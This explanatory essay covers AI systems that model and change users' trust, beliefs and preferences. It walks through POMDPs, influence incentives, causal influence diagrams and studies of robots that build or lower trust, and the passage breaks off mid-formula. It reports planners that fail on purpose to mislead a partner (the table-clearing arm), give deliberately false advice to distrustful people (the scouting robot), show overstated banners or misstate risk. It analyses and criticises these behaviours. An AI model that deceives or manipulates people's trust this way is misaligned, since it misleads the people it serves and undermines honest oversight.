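# Planning over the user's mind: when AI systems gain by changing what people believe, trust and want

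## Planning with a model of the user's mind

Some AI systems keep estimates of their users' mental states, meaning whatever in a person determines how they judge and act, such as trust, beliefs, moods and preferences. A tutoring robot may estimate how much long division a pupil has mastered, and a robot arm may estimate how far its human partner trusts it. Other systems, such as video recommenders and chatbots trained on users' ratings, may contain no estimate that a programmer could identify. But their reward during training still depends on people's mental states, because those states affect how people respond.

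Both kinds of system can gain by changing the person's mind. Sometimes that change is the whole purpose, as in teaching. But a robot can also fail on purpose to lower its partner's trust, and a feed can shift users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. Much the same mathematics underlies all of these cases and predates the systems.

### Decisions when part of the world is hidden

The standard model of decisions that unfold over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an MDP as a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state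 s. An MDP has the Markov property, which means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

A system in an MDP needs a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. A good policy collects a lot of reward over its horizon, the number of future steps that count. The horizon can be a fixed number of steps. It can also be infinite, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards weigh less, which comes to the same thing as a chance of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step. The best value obtainable from a state then satisfies

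V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ], summing over the possible next states s′.

The first term is the action's immediate reward, and the second is the value of what it leads to later. Most of the problems with planning over users' minds come from the second term, which a myopic system leaves out.

An MDP assumes that the system can see which state it is in. Nobody can see another person's trust. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the system receives only observations, whose probabilities depend on the state, and it keeps a belief state: a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. After taking action a and observing o, it updates that distribution by Bayes' rule:

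b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), summing over the possible previous states s,

where O(s′, a, o) is the chance of observing o on arriving in s′. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east works nine times in ten and otherwise goes west. The robot starts out equally likely to be in any of the three lookalike squares, tries to move east, and does not see the goal. Its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another try with the same result they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot has learned a good deal about where it is from failing to see something.

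A POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does both. This starts to matter when the hidden state is a person's trust instead of the corridor square. A robot that reaches for a fragile glass learns whether its partner trusts it, and also changes that trust.

### How trust becomes a means

In an example with invented numbers, a navigation app suggests either a small or a large detour to a commuter each morning. The small detour saves one minute, and the driver always follows it. The large one saves ten minutes, but a driver with low trust in the app follows it only 20 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a driver with high trust. Every detour works, and after following any detour, a driver has high trust from then on. The app's objective is minutes saved, with no term for trust.

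Suppose trust starts low and only one morning counts. The small detour is worth 1 minute and the large one 2 on average, so the app proposes the large one. If two mornings count, proposing the large detour twice is worth 2 + 3.4 = 5.4 minutes. The second morning adds only 3.4 because there is only a 20 percent chance that the first trip has won the driver's trust. Proposing the small detour first and the large one second is worth 1 + 9 = 10 minutes. An app that plans for both mornings therefore gives up a minute on the first to gain trust for the second, even though nobody programmed it to seek the driver's trust.

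The calculation needs a trust dynamics model, which describes how the driver's trust changes after each success or failure, and a trust-behaviour model, which describes how the driver acts at a given level of trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot planner that used both kinds of model, learned from data. Trust was a hidden part of the state, and the reward covered only the task. The planner nevertheless acted to build trust and, in some conditions, to lower it. Chen and colleagues write that these behaviours "emerge automatically" from the model.

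Suppose the app can also show a banner on arrival that overstates what the large detour saved, or would have saved, and that the banner alone is enough to make the driver trusting by the next morning. The best plan is now to propose the large detour straight away and show the banner, for a total saving of 2 + 9 = 11 minutes. The app plans by the same calculation as before, but adding the banner makes it choose a lie over the honest small detour.

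### Modelling, influence, incentive and manipulation

The app models a mental state when it estimates the driver's trust, but making the estimate doesn't affect the driver. If the app starts with a 50 percent probability that trust is high, and the driver ignores a large detour, that probability falls to 11 percent.

Influence is a change in the user's mental state relative to a stated baseline, such as the trust the driver would have had without the app. Influence doesn't require a model of the user. A printed road atlas that is wrong twice loses its reader's trust, even though nothing in it represents readers.

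An influence incentive exists when changing the user's mental state serves the system's objective better than leaving it alone. Only the two-morning app has this incentive, although the one-morning app's detours change the driver's trust in the same way.

Manipulation is a wrongful kind of influence. Most people would call the false banner manipulation and few would say the same of the small detour, yet the same incentive favours both. What makes the difference is disputed. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds four possible elements of manipulation in the literature: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

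Carroll and colleagues also warn that a system may never act on an incentive to manipulate, because it had too little data or training, lacks the capacity, or learned a policy that was good enough but not optimal. Conversely, a randomly initialized system could manipulate someone by chance. Still, they expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. That seems right, and it makes these incentives worth looking for before deployment, when there is no behaviour to examine yet.

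### Two routes to the incentive

One route is deliberate: a designer gives the planner a variable for the user's mental state. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, do this with a language-model system for health counselling called PUMA. It keeps a probability distribution over the user's hidden state and a learned model of how each kind of reply changes that state. It scores a candidate action a by

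G(a) = E[ remaining uncertainty about the user's next state ] + E[ −log p_pref(the user's next reply) ]

and picks the action with the lowest score. The first term favours replies that reveal more about the user. The second favours replies after which the user is likely to say what p_pref, a distribution over preferred outcomes, rates highly. The preferences in p_pref belong to the system, so whoever sets them decides which way the system steers the patient.

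The other route needs no variable that represents the user's mind. Clicks, approval and watch time all depend on what users think and feel, so a policy trained to raise these measures can learn to influence those thoughts and feelings. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that nudges people into starting a long video series, which they keep watching because of the hours they have already put in.

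Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, come close to a laboratory version. They train a dialogue policy on simulated users, with tasks in emotional support, price negotiation and persuading people to donate. The simulator keeps a record of each user's beliefs, desires, intentions and mood. It sorts every utterance from the policy into attempts to influence, requests for information and social talk, and only attempts to influence can alter the beliefs, desires and intentions. The policy sees the conversation and the task information but never the record. In the donation task it earns 1 if the user has voluntarily committed to donate by the end, and 0 otherwise. With a user who starts out unwilling, the road to that 1 leads through a mind the policy cannot see. (A separate value model, which helps assign credit during training,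 does see the record. Training on real people would lack even that, and the incentive would remain.)

In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also simulate users with changing mental states, including a history of the user's trust. They show the state to a teacher model, collect its replies, and train student models to imitate those replies without seeing the state. The students improved by 27 to 41 percentage points at generating answers that follow a user's preferences. Both projects teach a model to infer simulated users' mental states, but only the donation policy is rewarded for changing them. Imitation is not a complete safeguard, since a student can copy a persuasive teacher.

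General-purpose models can already plan how to influence beliefs when asked to. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave six language models goals such as getting Liam to believe, correctly, that Ava is in the break room. The models could not use conversation to persuade the characters, so they had to move people and objects between rooms so that each character saw or missed the right events. GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded on about 80 percent of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. Both humans and models did worse when the goal was a false belief. It remains an open question whether a given system's training rewards using this skill.

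### A test on a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check for this without running the system. The method uses a causal influence diagram, a graph with three kinds of node: decisions, utilities (the rewards the system maximizes) and structure nodes for everything else. Arrows show what affects what. They never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

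A small diagram for a recommender has a decision (the recommendation), a structure node (the user's taste) and a utility (clicks). The recommendation affects clicks directly, because people click on what is in front of them. It also affects taste, and taste affects clicks:

recommendation → taste → clicks

recommendation → clicks

The concept that matters is the instrumental control incentive. Call the decision D, the total reward U and the variable in question X. Imagine that X takes the value it would have had under some alternative decision d, while everything else responds to the decision the system really made, and write the reward in that imagined case as U with subscript X_d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

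E_π*[ U_{X_d} | what the system observes ] ≠ E_π*[ U | what the system observes ].

For the recommender, this means keeping the video on the screen fixed, replacing the user's taste with the one a different video would have produced, and checking whether expected clicks change. If they do, the recommender can affect clicks by changing the user's taste.

Applying the test doesn't require computing these expectations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The recommender's diagram has such a path through the user's taste, so it admits an incentive to control taste. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong emotions could raise the click rate.

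The system has an incentive to change users' taste only if the diagram has arrows from recommendation to taste and from taste to clicks. Without the first arrow, the system can't affect taste. Without the second, recommendations still change what people like, but only as a side effect that gains the system nothing. The same reasoning applies to the navigation app. The one-morning app passes the test because tomorrow's trust has no arrow into today's minutes, while the two-morning app fails it.

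Keeping the user's mental state out of the reward does not by itself remove the incentive to change it. The recommender's reward is based on clicks and leaves out taste, yet the recommender can still gain by changing the user's taste. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) makes the general point that the incentive remains whenever the omitted state interacts with something the reward counts.

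A diagram "admits" an incentive if some set of numbers compatible with its arrows would produce that incentive. No numbers can produce it if the path is missing, but even when the path is present, the incentive's strength is unknown and could be zero. The theorem covers one decision at a time, but choosing a whole policy for an MDP can count as one decision, and an analyst can also fix the system's later choices and study the present one.

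Drawing the diagram is the harder problem. The analyst has to know which arrows exist and decide what to include as a node, and the analysis will not reveal a problem with the user's tastes if the diagram omits them. Choosing the nodes is difficult partly because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the boundary between a person's preferences and their beliefs is far from clear.

### Why designers want such models anyway

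The diagram for a tutor has the same shape (help → knowledge → reward). The test correctly flags the tutor's incentive to change what pupils know, but a tutor without that incentive would be useless.

Ramachandran, Sebo and Scassellati built such a tutor in 2019 (*Personalized Robot Tutoring using the Assistive Tutor POMDP (AT-POMDP)*). Its model has 32 states, combining four levels of knowledge, two levels of engagement and four stages of attempting a problem. The robot observes whether an answer is right and how quickly the pupil gave it, then chooses among six options, which range from doing nothing to giving hints, showing worked examples or taking a break for tic-tac-toe. It earns reward when a pupil moves up in knowledge or engagement, minus a penalty for the time the help takes. Twenty-eight fourth-graders practised long division with a robot over five sessions, half of them under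 this policy and half under a fixed sequence of help. On average, the POMDP group closed 41 percent of the gap between their first score and full marks, while the other group closed 8 percent. However, the POMDP group had started lower, and the two groups finished with almost equal scores, at .53 and .54. With 14 children in each group, the difference in starting scores was not statistically significant. The result is promising but needs a larger study. Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues also sped up adults' learning on two concept-learning tasks by planning over an estimate of what the learner knew (*Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, 2016).

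Luo and colleagues imagine a counselling patient who says, "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks." The patient may be worried about side effects, pleased with their progress, or quietly thinking of stopping. Each possibility calls for a different reply, but a system that stores only the patient's words cannot tell which one applies.

Ordinary assistants face a similar difficulty. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) treats working with a language-model agent as a POMDP whose hidden state is what the user wants, which may change from turn to turn. *BASIS* (2026) covers requests based on a mistaken belief about the facts, where an agent that simply obeys fails to do what the user meant.

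When people work alongside machines, the argument for influencing their trust is about safety. Users who trust a machine too much fail to step in when it is about to go wrong, and users who trust it too little don't use it. Chen and colleagues found that people new to their robot stopped its arm as it reached for a wine glass that it could carry, and concluded that a robot should monitor its partner's trust and influence that trust until it matches what the robot can do.

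## A table-clearing robot that fails on purpose

The wine glass in that study belongs to a table-clearing game for one person and one robot arm. The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and the glass. At each step the arm reaches for one of the remaining objects, and the person either lets it carry on or steps in and moves the object by hand. Chen and colleagues told every participant how the team scores:

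| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Arm fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the bottle carries no penalty because the person can pick it up again, whereas the fish would spill and the glass would break. The zeros in the last row reflect an assumption that it is always better for the arm to succeed than for the person to take over, because it saves the person effort.

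### How trust moves and what it does

Chen and colleagues fitted their two models of trust to usable data collected online from 222 people. Each person watched a video of the arm reaching for an object, chose whether to step in, watched the outcome, and answered four questions, such as how far they could count on the robot to do its job. The researchers used the average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, as their measure of the person's trust. The arm always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another.

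The trust dynamics model is a straight line with Gaussian noise, fitted separately for each kind of outcome e (the arm moves a bottle, the arm drops the glass, the person takes the can, and so on):

next trust = α_e × trust + β_e + noise

In the fitted lines, trust rises after a success, falls after a failure, and stays level or dips slightly when the person steps in. The higher the trust, the more a failure lowers it and the less a success raises it, because the lines' slopes α are below 1. If the line for failures had a slope α of 0.6 and an intercept β of 0.6 (invented numbers), trust of 6 would fall to 4.2, but trust of 3 would fall only to 2.4.

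The trust-behaviour model has two steps, both using the sigmoid S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Trust θ first sets b, the person's estimate of the chance that the arm will succeed with the object it is reaching for:

b = S(γθ + η), with γ and η fitted for each object.

The person then lets the arm proceed with probability

P = S( b × success reward + (1 − b) × failure reward ).

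Someone who thinks the arm has an even chance of succeeding with the glass faces an expected score of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−9) = −3, and S(−3) is about 5 percent. If b rises to 0.9, the expected score becomes 1.8 and S rises to 86 percent. For a bottle, S is already 62 percent at b = 0.5, and complete confidence raises it only to 73 percent. So the arm can start on the bottles with almost anyone, but it needs a trusting partner before it reaches for the glass.

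Chen and colleagues also fitted a rival model in which the person's estimates of the arm never change. It explained people's choices almost as well as the trust model, with a log-likelihood of −156.40 against −153.37, and used one fitted number per object instead of two. This comparison alone might not justify modelling trust, but the experiments provide stronger evidence for it.

### Leaving the glass until last

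The experiments compared the trust-aware planner with a myopic one that ignored trust. The arm never failed in either condition. The myopic planner started with the most valuable object, the glass, then took the can and then the bottles. The trust-aware planner started with the bottles and left the glass until last. It had no access to the participants' trust ratings, so it estimated trust from what happened at the table.

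Among 201 people who watched videos online, teams with the trust-aware planner scored significantly higher (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006). People took over 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass. With a real robot and 20 people in the lab, the gap was wider (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004). Takeovers dropped to zero for the can and fell by 71 percent for the glass. Chen and colleagues suggest that some online participants weren't paying full attention.

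Average trust, however, rose in both conditions as people watched the arm succeed, and it did not differ significantly between them. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of difference partly to a primacy effect: early successes raise trust more than late ones, so the myopic robot's early successes with the glass and the can made up for the extra takeovers. Because the trust-aware planner didn't leave people more trusting, its advantage seems to have come from reaching for the glass when their trust was near its peak instead of at the start.

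It seems fair to object that the experiments mainly compare two orders of work, and that a designer could have written "easy things first" by hand. The planner's ability to respond to a particular person matters more once the arm can fail.

### Fumbling the bottles

Chen and colleagues next computed what the planner would do if the arm dropped the glass nine times in ten. They used the learned model instead of testing this on people.

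Leaving the glass to such an arm is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.8 points on average, and a takeover is worth 0, so the team now does better if the person steps in. If the arm cannot fail on purpose, the planner has it reach for the glass first, because people trust the arm least at the start and are most likely to stop it then.

Chen and colleagues then allowed the arm to fail on purpose with any object and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The planner now starts with the can. If the person steps in, it infers that trust is already low and moves on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person lets the arm take the can, it infers that trust is high. It then fails on purpose with the bottles and reaches for the glass last, when the person is likely to take over.

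The decision rule shows why the can is a good test of the partner's confidence in the arm. Suppose the robot thinks its partner is equally likely to put the arm's chance of success at 0.5 or at 0.9, whatever the object. A partner with the lower estimate lets the robot move the can 27 percent of the time, and one with the higher estimate does so 80 percent of the time. If the partner doesn't step in, the probability that they hold the higher estimate rises from 50 to 75 percent. With the bottle, it would rise only to 53 percent. With the glass, it would rise to 95 percent, but the robot would risk the breakage it is trying to avoid.

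The lower reward for bottles also makes deliberate failure more worthwhile. Fumbling all three loses the robot at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be about 38 percentage points. The robot's designers had given it the option of failing on purpose, with little reward to lose and no penalty for misleading the person.

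### Maximizing trust and maximizing performance

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that maximizes the person's trust instead of the team's score. The trust-maximizing planner reaches for the glass straight away, because a person who steps in never sees the arm drop it. If the person doesn't step in, an early failure reduces trust less than a later one would.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, the performance-maximizing planner averaged −1.36 points and the trust-maximizing one −1.65. The 2020 journal version gives −1.33 and −1.67, and in it Chen and colleagues describe the difference as small, about a tenth of the spread between runs. But the trust-maximizing planner protects trust partly by hiding the arm's weakness, and a company that judged its robots by customers' trust ratings would select for the same behaviour.

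Neither planner did well, since a person who cleared the whole table by hand would have scored 0. If the arm never dropped the can, an average of −1.36 means that people let the arm handle the glass in at least one run in six. Even in the model built from people's own responses, fumbling bottles on purpose is a weak way to get people to move the glass themselves.

Some later planners put people's beliefs directly into the goal. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a route planner for a self-driving car, tested with 21 people in a driving simulator. In the paper's example, the driver's trust must not fall below 2 out of 7 and must have at least an even chance of being 6 or higher on arrival. Neither requirement depends on how good the car is. By choosing the roads, the planner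 also chooses which incidents the driver sees the car handle.

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built a planner for a car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. Drivers who expect the robot to give way tend not to let it in, so the planner pays a cost when the driver comes to see it as defensive. It weighs this against a cost for erratic driving:

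belief cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost, with β between 0 and 1.

In a user study, people trusted this car significantly more than cars that kept drivers uncertain by behaving unpredictably, and it performed the task about as well. The objective still rewards the car for making the driver believe it will not yield, whether or not that is true.

### Right about the glass, wrong about the bottles

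One can reasonably defend the robot's deliberate fumbling. The person ends up correctly expecting the robot to fail with the glass. The person and the robot share a score, no bottle breaks, and the glass is more likely to survive. Chen and colleagues describe the planner as calibrating trust.

But the evidence is false. The arm can move bottles perfectly well, and the person has just watched it fail to. The plan works because the model treats trust as a single number for the whole robot, so that failures with bottles lower people's confidence about the glass. For the same reason, the person comes away too pessimistic about everything else. In a second game they might take over bottles that the arm could easily carry. The planner ignores this cost because its calculation stops when the table is clear. (Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model with several dimensions of trust could be more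 accurate.)

Whether the person's trust counts as calibrated depends on the definition. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), research on automation treats trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. This condition arguably holds here, since the planner stages failures only because the arm really does drop glasses. But that link depends on the reward table. If a takeover of the glass earned 5 points, the same planner could gain by fumbling bottles even if the arm never dropped anything by accident. Trust based on real performance doesn't depend on the designer's rewards in this way.

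*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes the usual test, in which researchers vary how trustworthy a system is and measure how much people rely on it. The fumbling robot could pass this test even though it fails on purpose, because people would rely on it less when it was likely to drop the glass.

The plan also assumes that human teammates won't suspect deliberate deception. Chen and colleagues state this expectation and conclude that trust will depend mainly on how able the robot seems. Someone who knew the fumbling was deliberate would learn nothing from it about the arm's grip and would have a new reason to doubt the robot.

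An experiment by Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, gives some idea of how much trust a robot might lose if people discovered that it had failed on purpose. Participants followed a human or robotic partner through a simulated military mission until they ran into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. People's views of the partner's ability recovered after either explanation, but their views of its benevolence and integrity recovered only after the admission of error. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot. This evidence is only indirect, because trading safety for speed is not deception, but a robot caught fumbling on purpose would also have to explain a choice.

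### Would it work on people?

Later experiments have tested parts of the plan. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a water bottle in the trash. An operator staged the failures by controlling the arm remotely, but participants were not told about the operator. Before each video, they bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence, which gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

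When the gripper failed to open and pushed the bottle along, the average score fell by 3.4 points. After two videos of successful attempts, it was higher than before the failure. A staged failure can therefore lower expectations sharply, but only briefly, so the robot would have to reach for the glass soon afterwards, as Chen and colleagues' planner does. Some failures had little effect. When the arm threw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle, the score did not fall, and 42 percent of those viewers counted the attempt as a success.

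However, these bets were always about the same task. The plan works only if seeing the robot slip with a bottle leads people to guard a wine glass, and Violette and colleagues did not test that step.

Responses to scripted errors also vary with the task. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), robots made deliberate mistakes while bathing or feeding people. Younger adults' trust in the bathing robot dropped and then returned to its starting level even though the mistakes continued, while their trust in the feeding robot stayed low. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology after a scripted failure restored most of the lost trust in a delivery task but only part of it in an information task. A planner trained to predict trust in one setting could badly mispredict people's trust in another.

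In a study with people in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), participants became more involved when the robot deliberately made a task harder by unbalancing a pendulum. None of these experiments tested the whole sequence of probing someone's trust, lowering it with staged failures and handing over the dangerous object.

### If the robot could say so

Chen and colleagues say their arm communicated through failure because it could not speak. Suppose it could say that it drops glasses nine times in ten. Someone who fully believed this would put its chance of success, b, at 0.1, and the decision rule gives less than one chance in a thousand that they would leave the glass to the arm. Even a sceptic whose estimate fell from 0.9 to just 0.5 would let the arm proceed only 5 percent of the time. The warning also would not change the person's opinion of how well the arm handles the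 bottles and the can, so the team could earn up to 2.9 points, whereas the planner that failed on purpose averaged −1.36.

Chen and colleagues anticipate this and reply that people may not listen. They point out that Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but a driver may ignore the warning after thousands of miles without trouble. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) provides evidence for this worry. It describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two-thirds of people let a robot's random advice change their minds, although the researchers had told them that the robot's abilities were limited and its advice could be wrong.

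Those warnings were general, and people heard them in advance. A warning about a particular glass, given as the arm reaches for it, may work better. The most relevant test is in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025). Participants got advice from an AI system while answering science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosing patients. After each problem, they rated their trust in the system out of 10. When trust was above 8, the system added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10 to 23 percent and improved the accuracy of people's decisions by 8 to 20 percent. Giving such reasons every time helped less.

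Like the table-clearing planner, this system acts when trust is high, but it lowers people's reliance by giving them arguments they can check. Srinivasan and Thomason also showed users with low trust a message that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning, but this small deception did not help.

Srinivasan and Thomason's results also cast doubt on how well a robot could infer trust from a single reach for a can. When they tried to estimate participants' trust from the interactions, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust participants reported directly.

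People can also learn how to interpret a machine's statements about itself. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI system was and had to judge whether its answer was right. With feedback after every answer, they improved steadily, even when high confidence meant the system was less likely to be right. A user with only one wine glass on the table doesn't get this repeated feedback. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes structured first sessions in which users experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. It also mentions movements that express inability, which would suit a robot arm without a voice. In a first session, users could let the table-clearing robot try to pick up a plastic wine glass and drop it, so they see a real failure without anything breaking.

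A planner that could speak might still gain by lying. The team does better when the person takes over the glass from the arm if the arm's chance of dropping it is above 25 percent. If the arm drops it 30 percent of the time, and says so to someone who believes it, that person still leaves the glass to the arm 35 percent of the time. Claiming to drop nearly every glass would bring this close to zero and raise the team's expected score. If the drop rate is 20 percent, the team does better when the arm takes the glass, so the planner gains by claiming that the arm never drops anything. Telling the truth works well for the team's score when the risk is very high or very low, but misstating the risk raises the expected score in between.

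A designer could require the robot's warnings to match its own estimate of the risk, but then the estimate has to be right. *CRiDiT* (2026), a test system for adjusting people's trust in a chatbot, used the chatbot's score of 0.925 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as a stand-in for its true reliability. Users' initial trust, calculated from a questionnaire, ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so the system classed the user as trusting the chatbot too little at the start of all 15 sessions.

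## A scouting robot that gains from being distrusted

The table-clearing robot gained from lower trust because it dropped wine glasses and its partner did not. A robot can also gain from distrust when its judgement is better than the person's. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a robot scout that had more information than the person it advised. The robot's best plan was sometimes to give that person bad advice.

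### Advice at fifteen sites

The robot and the person search 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site first, then advises the person either to put on heavy protective gear or to go in without it. Guo and colleagues combined injuries and lost time into a single score. In points lost, one site costs the team:

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Gear | 61 | 50 |
| No gear | 110 | 6 |

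With these trade-offs, gear is worth wearing if the chance of a threat is above about 47 percent. That chance varies by site, with every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The person has a rough estimate from intelligence reports, and the robot's scan gives a better one.

The model represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, α and β, keep a running tally of the person's good and bad experiences with the robot. The average level of trust is

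trust = α / (α + β)

and this is also the probability that the person follows the robot's advice. When the advice matches what the person finds at the site, α grows by 10. When it doesn't, β grows by 20, because failures of automation tend to affect trust more than successes do. (The formula printed in the paper swaps success and failure, but the simulations behave as described here.) The person judges the advice this way whether or not they followed it.

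### Ignoring the advice or doing the opposite

The planner also needs an assumption about what people do when they don't follow advice. In the disuse model, which most earlier work assumed, the person ignores the robot and relies on the intelligence report. In the reverse psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot says.

Suppose the robot knows that a site is safe, and the person it is advising has a trust of 0.2. If this person does the opposite of what the robot says when they distrust it, honest advice to leave gear off leads them to wear it 80 percent of the time, for an average loss of 41 points. Telling them to wear gear reduces the average loss to 15 points, because they leave it off 80 percent of the time. For such a person, trust of 0.2 is as useful to the robot as trust of 0.8. Trust of 0.5 is the least useful, because the person is then equally likely to wear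 gear whatever the robot says.

In the disuse model, the person ignores advice they distrust and would wear gear half the time if left alone. The average loss is 24 points with honest advice and 32 with false advice. Honest advice does better at every level of trust above zero, and the robot's better information helps more as trust rises. The robot therefore has nothing to gain from lowering trust. Guo and colleagues found one exception, in which a planner that treated the intelligence report as the true level of danger preferred low trust because the person would then do better alone.

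### Why distrust is easier to reach

Under reverse psychology, the robot does best when trust is far from 0.5 in either direction. If α and β are both 100, one success raises trust to 110/210, or 0.524, while one failure lowers it to 100/220, or 0.455, almost twice as far from neutral. Failing makes the person predictable faster, so at neutral trust, and even slightly above it, the best plan is to give wrong advice. The wrong advice lowers trust further, which increases the robot's gain from giving wrong advice again.

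The same numbers limit how much trust the robot can earn with honest advice. Threats occur by chance, so even a robot that knew the exact danger at every site would match what the person finds only about three times in four. With failures counting double, trust in that robot would settle near 0.6 over a long mission. A robot that always gave the opposite advice would be right one time in four. Trust in it would settle near 0.14, so the person would reject its advice and do what the robot intended 86 percent of the time. If successes and failures counted equally, trust would settle at 0.75 and 0.25 for the two robots, and distrust would have no advantage over trust.

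### What the wrong assumption costs

Guo and colleagues ran each combination of objective, assumed behaviour and actual behaviour 10,000 times. These are the average scores for an accurate robot whose partner starts with trust of 0.33:

| Robot's objective | Robot assumes distrustful people | Score if they do the opposite | Score if they ignore advice | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | do the opposite | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
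| Task only | ignore advice | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |
| Task plus trust bonus | do the opposite | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Task plus trust bonus | ignore advice | −877 | −713 | 0.48 |

If distrustful people really do the opposite of what the robot recommends, a robot that expects this deceives them and scores −768. That is better than the −798 it averages with a partner whose trust starts at 0.67. A robot that expects people to ignore its advice is honest and scores −878, so deception gains 110 points.

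If people ignore the advice, the mistaken assumption lowers the score by 98 points (−809 against −711). Someone whose trust has fallen to 0.22 also still follows the robot about one time in five, and may then walk into a threat without gear because the robot advised against it, expecting them to do the opposite. A designer who had to choose one assumption for everybody would need just under half of distrustful people to do the opposite for deception to improve the average score.

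The real share is probably much lower. Guo and colleagues support the reverse psychology model with research on how people deal with each other, not with robots. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, put 24 students through a similar mission with 40 sites. With an adviser that kept its own fixed priorities, the students' average trust was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet they followed its advice at 28 sites. The reverse psychology model predicts about 17. The disuse model fits if the students' own judgement agreed with the advice about half the time. (A rating on a slider need not equal a probability of following advice, so this comparison is rough.)

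In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates discussed questions that had two possible answers with GPT-4.5, a 2025 language model. In one condition, the model argued for the wrong answer to each of the first four questions, so doing the opposite of what it said would have worked every time. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation and noticed the errors, rating their frequency at 5.6 out of 7. On the fifth question, which the students were unsure about, the model argued against each student's initial answer, and 61 percent still switched to the model's answer. On the fourth question, where the students who disagreed with the model had started out confident, 35 percent of them switched. If the students had been doing the opposite of what the model said, they would hardly ever have switched.

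A robot that wrongly assumes distrustful people will do the opposite of what it recommends might never discover the mistake from its own experience. Suppose it recommends gear at an obviously safe site and the person goes in without it. The person could be doing the opposite of what the robot says or just ignoring it. If the robot honestly advised against gear, it could tell which, because only someone doing the opposite would put the gear on. But the robot doesn't give honest advice to people who distrust it.

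The trust model also treats a lie like an honest mistake. But *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on how machines can plan around people's expectations, warns that people may judge a lie much more harshly.

Correcting the model of the person would remove much of the problem without changing the robot's reward. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) uses a version of the disuse model in which people who don't follow the advice usually pick whatever looks best to them. This removes the manipulation as long as the robot and the person have the same values. If their values differ, a robot that gave speed more weight than the person did could build trust with advice the person liked, then use that trust to hurry them into dangerous sites.

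### Paying for correct advice

Guo and colleagues kept the reverse psychology model and changed the reward:

R_t(k) = R_m(k) + λ(k) × 1(A_k), with λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k))

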